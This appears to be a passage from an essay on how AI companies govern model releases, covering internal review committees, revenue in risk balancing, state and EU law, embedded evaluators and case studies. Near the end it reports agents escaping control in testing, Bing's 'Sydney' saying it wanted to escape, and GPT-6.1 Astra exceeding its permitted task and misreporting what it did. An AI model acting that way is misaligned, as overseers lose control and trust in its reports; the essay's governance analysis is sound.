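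Much of this disagreement comes from the promise. A limit on the rate protects each chatbot user. Someone in the 5% who asks about a drug dose faces a risk of 1 in 2,000, however few others have access. The small release easily meets a limit on total harm, which protects the public.

The company can't fairly choose whichever reading suits it at the time. If the chatbot grew to 2 million relevant conversations a week, the promised rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 200 harmful answers, while a cap of 20 a week would require a rate of 1 in 100,000. A company that says only the total matters should therefore agree now to keep the cap as its business grows. If it refuses, it probably cares more about launching than about which reading is right.

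Because the company published a rate, people were entitled to rely on it. Volunteers who know the real figure can accept the extra risk for themselves, so the small release is defensible if the company asks them first. But their consent does not cover other people who may be affected, such as a sick child a volunteer asks about.

### Whether revenue belongs on the scale

The filter creates a conflict between two interests of the same users, who want safe answers but also want their questions answered. The company may prefer one solution, but it has no overwhelming reason to. A committee's judgement is useful here because any fixed rule would sometimes be wrong. The trade-off between persistence and staying within scope in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was partly a conflict of this kind.

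A conflict between safety and revenue is different because the company gains from one answer. In constitutional law, courts refuse to weigh some aims at all, and *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* gives racial purity as an example. Earning money is a legitimate aim for a company, but the company made its promise partly to assure people that sales would not decide when the chatbot was safe enough. If lost sales can justify breaking the promise, the promise does not protect people when they need it most.

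Ross's view of self-interest supports the same conclusion. He thought we can see pursuing our own pleasure as a duty only if we see that pleasure as a good an impartial spectator would approve. An impartial spectator has no reason to care which of two companies makes a sale. The earlier example counted the company's entire $40 million loss from a delay as a loss to society. If $30 million of that went to a rival as profit, society would lose only $10 million. The delay avoided $60 million of expected harm, so its net benefit would be $50 million instead of $20 million.

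Money can still matter for reasons an impartial spectator would recognise. A small company might run out of cash, dismiss its safety staff and leave existing customers without support. Its promises to employees and investors also create duties. A committee could consider such effects if management gave evidence for them. It can check a claim that the company will be unable to pay salaries in March, but it can hardly check a claim that the company will lose momentum.

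The simplest arrangement is to leave sales forecasts out of the committee's papers and let management make any case about financial hardship separately. OpenAI's mission-only rule for directors follows a similar idea. Some commercial arguments will still be presented as concern for users, such as a claim that the public urgently needs the product. The committee can ask whether it would accept the same argument from the rival.

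### Fair procedure when people still disagree

Reasonable people will sometimes grade the same loss differently even with revenue off the scale. Norman Daniels and James Sabin dealt with a similar problem in health care, where money is limited and people disagree about which patients should come first. Their framework, accountability for reasonableness, starts from the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out its four conditions:

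- **Relevance:** the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant.
- **Publicity:** the public can see both the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can revise it.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the other conditions are met.

The relevance condition would probably exclude the rival's launch date as a reason in itself, since it gives users no reason to accept more risk. The publicity condition would require the company to announce the rate of 1 in 2,000, which the volunteers need to know anyway. Appeals would have to be quick, but the company could publish its decision on the third day, take objections from staff and outside doctors until the sixth, and still have time to act before the rival's launch. For a model that could help with cyberattacks, the company might have to withhold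 technical details that an attacker could use.

A fair process can make a decision legitimate without making it correct, and that legitimacy also depends on who runs the process. A hospital committee that refuses one treatment to fund another usually has no profit to gain, whereas a company's committee is judging a launch that its employer wants. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI development also lacks medicine's common aims, duties to patients, long professional history, strong legal accountability and proven ways to turn principles into practice.

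These differences weaken the case for borrowing methods from medical ethics. A professional body can end the career of a physician who balances duties badly, but an AI developer's review committee usually answers to the company. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which drew on interviews with people who design and build AI systems, concluded that these people should not have to weigh the risks and benefits alone.

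### Can written reasons keep commercial pressure out?

Critics of case-by-case judgement say that commercial pressure enters through discretion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related objection to the way courts balance rights. He thought there were no rational standards for this balancing, so judges would weigh arbitrarily or from habit. Rights would then lose the "fire wall" that protects them from ordinary policy arguments.

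Alexy answers that the German court gave arguments for each grade, which others can examine. He adds that rights become disproportionately stronger as interference with them becomes more serious, so hardly anything can justify the worst violations. In *Robert Alexy's balancing*, Peixoto objects that the judge still chooses which principles count and how much each one weighs.

The chatbot case supports Peixoto. A committee member who wants the launch can make the test permit full release by grading an eleven-day lag behind a rival as a serious loss, without changing any of the figures. Judges can also resist this temptation more easily, since a German judge earns the same whoever wins, while a committee member may own shares in the company. Defenders of case-by-case judgement therefore need a way to limit the committee's freedom, and they have four main suggestions.

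#### Recorded reasons

A committee that gives written reasons has to name the considerations it relied on, and the reasons are most useful if it writes them before the release. American courts generally judge a government agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time and ignore reasons its lawyers think of later, even if they are better. A company could adopt the same rule for its own reviews.

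A skilled writer can still produce respectable reasons for almost any decision. The record is harder to manipulate if it includes what would have changed the committee's mind. For example, the committee might write that it would have refused the small release if the harmful-answer rate had exceeded 1 in 1,500. If the rate among volunteers then turns out to be 1 in 1,200, the committee has to stop the release or explain why it isn't doing so. Members who disagree should write their own opinions, because an agreed text tends to leave out the doubts that later readers most need.

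#### Precedent

If a committee has to treat similar cases alike, a concession has larger consequences, because every later team will ask for the same one. The requirement also makes favouritism easier to see. However, precedent can gradually weaken a standard. Suppose the committee allows a release to 5% of users, and each later request is half as large again as the last. The sixth such request would cover 57% of users, although each was only modestly larger than one the committee had already approved.

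Classical casuistry had a similar problem. Beauchamp writes that it declined after 1650, when people noticed that rival casuists could easily justify opposite conclusions, and that "moral laxity" destroyed it. Courts are better protected against this. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* points out that trained lawyers argue for each side, independent judges hear them both, and the loser can often appeal. But in clinical ethics, one or a few people often choose the cases for comparison and may have made them up.

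A review committee could copy some of this by giving one member access to all past decisions and the job of arguing against each release. It could also compare every request with the original 5% case, so that small steps don't add up unnoticed. Even then, a committee that decides only a few major releases a year will take a long time to build useful precedents.

#### The burden of proof

A company can require whoever wants a release to show that it meets the standard. The company then waits if the evidence is unclear or the considerations are evenly matched. This rule would reverse the result of Alexy's test for the small release to volunteers, where both sides had the same grade.

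The burden of proof matters even more when the committee reads test results. Suppose the engineers test their finished fix on 10,000 medical conversations and find no harmful answers. If critics have to prove that the chatbot breaks the promise, they have no evidence and the launch goes ahead. But a chatbot that gives harmful answers at twice the promised rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass this test about 14% of the time. If the company has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than promised, it needs about 30,000 conversations without a harmful answer.

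This protection would lead the company to hold back some models that meet its standard, unless it ran a larger test that tolerated a few harmful answers. A chatbot that exactly met the promised rate would get through 30,000 conversations without a harmful answer only 5% of the time, and one that was ten times safer would do so 74% of the time. The committee should choose the size of the test and the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise members can give way to pressure by deciding that they have seen enough evidence.

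#### Later audit

An auditor who reads many decisions together can find patterns that aren't visible in any single file. Suppose the committee marked 12 decisions in two years as close calls, and all 12 favoured launch. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. There might be an innocent explanation, such as managers submitting only well-prepared models, but the auditor would have good reason to read those 12 files carefully.

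An audit can also compare forecasts with results. The small release is forecast to produce about 15 harmful answers in three weeks, so 40 would suggest that the company's tests had missed something. A decision to wait is much harder to check, because nobody sees what the model would have done. Audits can therefore add to the reasons a committee already has to be too cautious.

An audit comes too late to protect anyone harmed by the release it examines, but review body members who expect one have a reason to be careful beforehand. That reason is much stronger if management can't choose the auditor, restrict the auditor's access to files or keep the findings private.

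## The case for moving the final decision outside the company

An auditor needs protection from management, but in most companies only management or the board can grant it. For this reason, people who want to move the final decision outside the company argue that a body the company creates, funds and can dissolve cannot settle a conflict to which the company is a party.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about who should pay for a broken boiler, and the landlord picks the arbitrator, pays the fee and can pick someone else next time. The tenant would have good reason to object, even if the arbitrator were completely honest. When an AI company appoints the people who review its decisions, the company is in the landlord's position, and everyone who might suffer harm is in the tenant's. In the example of the $40 million delay, other people bear nine tenths of any harm, but only the company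 and its appointees take part in the decision.

When a company chooses its own reviewers, the review can fail even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose half of all qualified experts would block a doubtful release, and a company's only reviewer is one of them. If the company replaces the reviewer with a randomly chosen expert after each block, it has a 7 in 8 chance of finding a more lenient one within three replacements, and it will keep the first one it finds.

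Fixed terms, funding paid in advance and notice periods make this harder. But a company has to agree to them, and it has the least reason to accept the ones that would restrict it most. The agreements behind OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are a partial exception, because two state attorneys general insisted on them.

An outside rule can also bind rivals, which no internal body can do. Suppose again that $30 million of the delay's $40 million cost is profit lost to competitors. If a regulator holds every company to the same standard, the delay costs this company only $10 million. Its share of the avoided harm is still $6 million, so waiting leaves it $4 million worse off instead of $34 million. The rule helps less if some rivals operate outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

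OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. Lehane called for mandatory national requirements, independent verification and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has its own reasons to want national rules, which would also restrain its competitors. Still, its description of the present system is hard to dismiss because the company benefits from that system.

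### How companies absorb their critics

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd study the people whom technology companies put in charge of ethics, calling them "ethics owners." An ethics owner has to turn a moral worry into something the company already knows how to do, such as a checklist, a measurement or a review meeting. Three beliefs common in Silicon Valley influence the result: that talented engineers can work out the right answer themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that a company can do only what the market allows.

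Suppose an employee worries that lonely people are becoming dependent on a chatbot. The company can measure how often the chatbot suggests talking to a friend, set a target and meet it. It has no equally convenient procedure for deciding whether it should sell the product to those people at all, so that question tends to go unasked. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes this pattern as responsibility becoming a matter of managing a process instead of a moral constraint.

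Metcalf and colleagues wrote before any AI developer had a safety framework. Procedures can change products as well as protect them. Anthropic, for example, spent years making its models harder to misuse because a written standard required it. Metcalf and colleagues' argument is more convincing for questions that a framework leaves out, such as whether to build a particular capability at all.

A more serious charge is "ethics washing", which means using ethical language and committees to look responsible, and often to keep regulators away, without changing what the company does. Wilfley and colleagues looked for signs of this in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between 2015 and 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a related word, and the article that used it most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title included it. "Safe" and related words appeared 687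 times in 2024 alone. These word counts can't show whether OpenAI's conduct was better or worse than its language. If a company prevents disasters and calls this safety, it does nothing wrong by avoiding the word "ethics".

Elettra Bietti accepts that companies misuse ethics, but in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) she argues that critics go wrong when they treat ethics itself as a public relations exercise. Moral philosophy includes asking whether a company should have so much power, and people need moral reasons to explain what is wrong with ethics washing. Her argument also applies to regulators, because a public body that takes over a decision from a company still has to weigh safety against other benefits.

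Frimpong distinguishes ethics washing from "ethics suppression", in which a company has real oversight that loses its influence when competition becomes intense. Frimpong coded the public record on four companies for five things: their ethics structures, the authority those structures had, the level of competitive pressure, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the eventual outcome. In the study, all four companies had visible ethics structures with little power over major decisions.

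The method can't support a strong conclusion. One person did all the coding and interviewed nobody. Frimpong also chose companies partly for their public disputes over governance or ethics, so the sample can't show how common such disputes are. The evidence of conflict was thinner at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, and the finding about Microsoft rests largely on the pressure the company faced. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for inside a company.

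Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board after the dismissal of Altman in November 2023. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves* (2024), an essay in The Economist, they wrote that they had once been hopeful about OpenAI's unusual structure but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to step in. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had since joined the board, replied that an outside law firm's review had not found that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary. Toner and McCauley's experience is therefore better evidence about who wins a struggle for control of a company than about ordinary release decisions.

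### What the law requires of internal review

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides whether to have a committee and what powers to give it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

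Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited statement can be fined up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the state attorney general (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments. Lawmakers also removed protection for contractors who report problems, and made risk assessments confidential for models that companies use only internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of these assessments.

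A $1 million fine would rarely change a release decision. In the running example, the company would pay up to $6 million for a delay, or $7 million if skipping the delay meant a certain $1 million fine. Because the delay costs $40 million, the state would have to prove more than 34 separate violations to make it worthwhile, compared with four at the original maximum fine. These figures may understate the fine's effect, because a company publicly found to have broken the law could lose customers and staff.

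SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities endanger public health or safety, or that it has broken the act. The company must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a yearly notice of their rights, and must send anyone who makes an internal report monthly updates on the investigation. Employees can sue if the company retaliates, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can win only injunctions and legal fees. An employee who loses valuable shares would have to seek compensation under another law.

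New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but thought it lacked "adequate specificity", and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The main difference for internal review may be who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator receives broad powers to make and enforce rules. If companies interpret a requirement too generously, the regulator might be able to tighten it without a new law.

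The European Union's Code of Practice goes into more detail about how a company is organised. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. They also agree to give the people assigned these tasks enough resources and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes.

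The AI Act has stronger penalties than either state law. The European Commission can fine a developer of these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, far more than the $34 million it would gain by refusing to wait. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives a body outside the company real power to stop a model, although a developer does not need the Commission's approval before each release.

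### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

California's SB 53 depends heavily on how a company words its own promises. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

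The framework called for additional safeguards at this level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have added them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model.

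OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It had no definitive test, so it relied on indirect ones and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

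Under the test for specification described earlier, a more exact rule is legitimate only if everyone who follows it also follows the original. If the original promise covered every model at the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's clarification fails the test because it created an exception. If the promise always required both conditions, the clarification changed nothing. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, explained its meaning when it released the model, and used its own committee's opinion as evidence that the model fell outside it. OpenAI's reading may be correct, but supporters of outside decisions want someone outside the company to answer such questions.

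No ruling or fine is known. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". The state may have looked into the complaint and found nothing wrong, or it may never have investigated. Companies still don't know how strictly California will interpret a framework, which was one of the most useful things the case could have settled.

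### Why legal force may produce narrower promises

In May 2026, less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company therefore follows the fuller of the two documents voluntarily.

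Besides leaving out the rule to halt development at the Critical level, the legal document is weaker in three ways:

- **Outside testing:** The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside organisations on evaluations and tests of its safeguards. In the legal document, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input.
- **The Safety Advisory Group:** The older document gives the committee defined jobs, such as approving threat models. The newer one mainly treats its recommendations as something that informs OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk.
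- **Internal deployment:** The older document covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The newer one covers them in some cases, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

The legal document is broader in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it uses the lower threshold for severe harm mentioned earlier. OpenAI must also show the Safety and Security Committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary any important changes. However, the document's levels for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and OpenAI does not tie particular safeguards to them. A watchdog would find it harder to make the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint under this document.

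The complaint may have had nothing to do with the wording, because a company also needs a document that follows the categories in the law. But the incentive to promise less would exist anyway. Suppose a company uses outside testers for nine of its ten models and runs out of time on the tenth. It has broken the law if it promised outside testing for every model, but not if it wrote that it "may" use outside testers. SB 53 doesn't reward the stronger promise, so a careful lawyer will advise against it.

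Supporters of the law can answer that a narrow promise someone can enforce is worth more than a broad one that a company can drop. The fuller document still influences what OpenAI does, and it led to the August pause on Astra work. Companies also can't escape legal risk just by moving their promises to a voluntary document. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, relies on older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies.

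If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason to take their voluntary promises more seriously, but also to publish fewer of them. A legislature or regulator can prevent the second effect by setting the minimum content. If it requires outside testing of every model above a certain level, a company gains nothing by writing only that it "may" arrange such testing.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

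In late 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators a regular place inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six members of METR's staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners, officials who work permanently inside large banks for a regulator. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

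OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. Each organisation has an agreed scope and can publish its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements address the problem of second-hand information. A part-time director sees a summary of the results, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access can look at the original tests and ask the engineers why one is missing. Outside researchers have already produced useful work with much less official standing. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day in August as OpenAI's technical report, so readers could compare the two.

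The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on power, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change. Neither arrangement lets the evaluators stop a release, so their main influence comes from persuading the company and from publishing. If an evaluator found a serious gap in the safeguards ten days before a launch, and the company asked for three weeks to check the report for confidential details, it could release the model before the problem became public. Companies could prevent this by agreeing not to release a model while they are holding up a report about it.

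Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR works with both developers, and losing access to either would damage its research. It might therefore hesitate to publish a harsh report, even though neither company pays it to stay silent. Publication rights reduce this risk because the company would have to end the arrangement publicly. SB 53 probably doesn't protect these evaluators, since it covers a developer's employees and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill.

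### Would an outsider decide better?

Outsiders usually know less than the people who built a model, and legal powers don't always solve this. The California attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but says the company refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

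Even if the state's account is right, it supports both sides. An outside body that can't find out what happened in July would struggle to judge a launch in August, but a company that withholds information from an investigator might also withhold it from its own directors. As with a part-time committee, the objection to an outside body is weaker if the regulator can refuse approval until the company hands over the evidence.

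Outside approval would also take time. If a regulator needs 90 days to review a model and a company finishes a better one every 60 days, customers will always be at least one version behind. The delay can reduce safety. Lehane describes a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A regulator might also be too cautious, for the same reason as an internal committee.

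A deadline would help, but the law has to specify what happens when the regulator misses it. If the release goes ahead automatically, a company might flood the regulator with documents in the final week. If the release remains blocked, an understaffed office could hold up the whole industry. One compromise is to require approval only for models that reach the highest capability thresholds and let companies release the rest after notifying the regulator.

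Companies can also capture a regulator, so that it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Toner and McCauley warned about this, and about rules that protect established companies from new competitors. California has a lot to lose if AI companies leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of the industry's venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, which is good evidence that depending on an industry doesn't always stop a government from acting against it.

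The federal government, by contrast, has backed a voluntary accord that leaves AI companies in charge of their own review. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the accord on "robust internal controls".

Some people have asked the courts to step in instead. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general requested a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Judges can stop a company more firmly than any internal committee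 can, but they have no staff of AI specialists and usually act after something has gone wrong. Courts are therefore better suited to enforcing a standard than to deciding whether each model meets it.

Most of these objections assume that an outside body would replace internal review, but its supporters can reply that the two would work together. The company's own staff would still run the tests, find problems early and fix most of them themselves. The outside body would decide only the disputed or most dangerous cases. It would also help internal reviewers, who could tell management that the outside body is likely to refuse a release, instead of having to win the argument alone.

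Access and penalties also work better together. In the running example, the company gains $34 million by breaking its promise to wait. If an outside body checks one release in ten and catches every breach in those it checks, the fine has to exceed $340 million to remove that gain. Even the EU's 3% fine would be too low for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which would pay $300 million. If evaluators inside the company see every release and report what they find to the regulator, any fine above $34 million is enough. California could do this by requiring embedded evaluators to send serious findings to the state and the company at the same time, but its current maximum fine would still be too low.

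## Do review bodies stop releases when stopping is costly?

No public case clearly shows an internal review committee blocking a finished model against management's wishes when doing so significantly hurt the company and nobody outside was watching. Such a case would be the best evidence that these committees stop releases under commercial pressure. Some cases come close. In others, a company bypassed its reviewers, or the reviewers approved something they should have refused. The argument for outside control would be much weaker if internal review bodies regularly stopped releases that their companies badly wanted.

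### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes Microsoft says date from 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald in June 2024, that he had heard Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test only from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early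 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Despite that denial, Microsoft has since confirmed that the test used GPT-4. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, the investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Indian users without their knowledge, after OpenAI had advised against the test. It is still unclear what the safety board did afterwards. Kokotajlo says that it did nothing, and Microsoft says that reviewers approved the full launch. Both could be true if the board learned of the test, reviewed the product and allowed the launch.

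Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and wanted its technology in Bing. Some of its executives also thought testing on customers was the right way to develop a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). He had a point, because ordinary users try things that testers never think of.

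A test on real users is useful only if the company acts on the results. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently met "Sydney", Bing Chat's troubling alter ego, months before the launch. In February 2023, Sydney told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, Microsoft launched the chatbot even though OpenAI had also warned the company about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers.

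The test probably did little harm, but it still counts against the safety board, because waiting for a review of a limited test would presumably have cost Microsoft much less than holding back the launch. Microsoft ran Bing and already had the model, so it could start the test without anyone else's help. Better voting rules or more independent members would not have changed that, but a technical lock might have, if it had kept Microsoft's systems from serving a new model to the public until the board entered its approval.

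Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company, adds that Altman did not tell the board about it. In the winter of 2022, he also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

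When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, his lawyer similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he had been asked to assume that the allegation was true, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Since Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

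### Axon's Taser drone

Axon's ethics board had less power than the joint safety board, since it could only advise. It had spent more than a year considering whether police should be able to use drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 a majority of its members advised Axon against even a small police trial.

A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within about ten days, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The company had not consulted the board about using them in schools. That use raised different problems from the police trial, including constant surveillance of children. Members who heard about the announcement shortly beforehand urged the company to hold back. Axon went ahead, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

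Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project as the resignations became public. He said the announcement was meant to start a discussion and that the drones were a long way from sale. The members who resigned thought Axon was exploiting a tragedy. Smith may well have believed the drones would save lives, but that was a reason to consult the board, because a company that is sure it is doing good is likely to overlook objections.

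The reviewers influenced the outcome only by resigning, which made the project embarrassing in a way that their advice had not. Axon also lost little by pausing, because it had no finished drone to sell and no customers waiting for one. Board members can resign only once, and the nine who did gave up their say over whatever Axon later did with the idea.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

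According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the passages about children were wrong and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The commercial pressure was to make the chatbots more engaging. Reuters reported separately that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained to staff that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. A bad rule is also easy to miss in a long document, and some of the people who signed this one may never have read those passages closely. Their approval would then have been careless rather than deliberate, which is hardly more reassuring.

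In January 2026, court records revealed internal Meta messages from 2024 about the company's AI companions. The records came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. In the messages, senior child-safety staff objected to companions that could have romantic or sexual conversations involving minors. According to notes of one meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be less restrictive than his staff proposed. An employee also wrote that safety staff had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

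Meta replied that the state had picked documents to give a false impression, and that even these messages showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. That is a fair point about explicit content, but it doesn't settle the broader question of romantic chatbots and parental controls. The state did select the messages from a much larger set, but they are still better evidence than an anonymous leak, because Meta could dispute them in court and did not say they were fabricated.

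This case should worry people who rely mainly on the power to stop a release. A binding vote would not have changed Meta's rules, because the people with a vote approved them. Writing the limits down in advance didn't help either, because the written limits were the problem. Some Meta staff understood the danger, but other people made the final decision. Parents or outside child-safety specialists would probably have objected to the passage as soon as they saw it, as almost everyone did once it was public.

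### The delays that OpenAI's board committee requested

Until 2026, there was little public evidence that a committee at a leading AI developer had ever delayed a release. On 12 May, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said management had not pushed back.

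Kolter was under oath, so the delays almost certainly happened. They are the clearest known case of a committee restraining a company, rather than a company restraining itself. They are also consistent with the committee's formal power to halt releases, which has some significance given the joint board's experience in India.

How much more the two formal delays show depends on facts that OpenAI has not published. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. If the committee had reviewed ten models, two delays would be one in five, but if it had reviewed 50, they would be one in 25. A three-day delay to finish a test also differs greatly from a three-month delay that lets a rival launch first.

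Management may not have pushed back because it respected the committee, because the delays did little harm to the business, or because it had already expected to miss the date. OpenAI had an interest in the first explanation because Musk was accusing it of abandoning its mission. The committee's many requests for information may be more important than the two formal delays. A director can ask for missing data without accusing anyone of recklessness, and management can end the resulting delay by providing it. But such requests can restrain a release only when more data could reveal or resolve the problem.

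### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, despite its "Critical" rating in cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 fell short because, in tests, it sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do without checking with the user. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, such as by giving an inaccurate account of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

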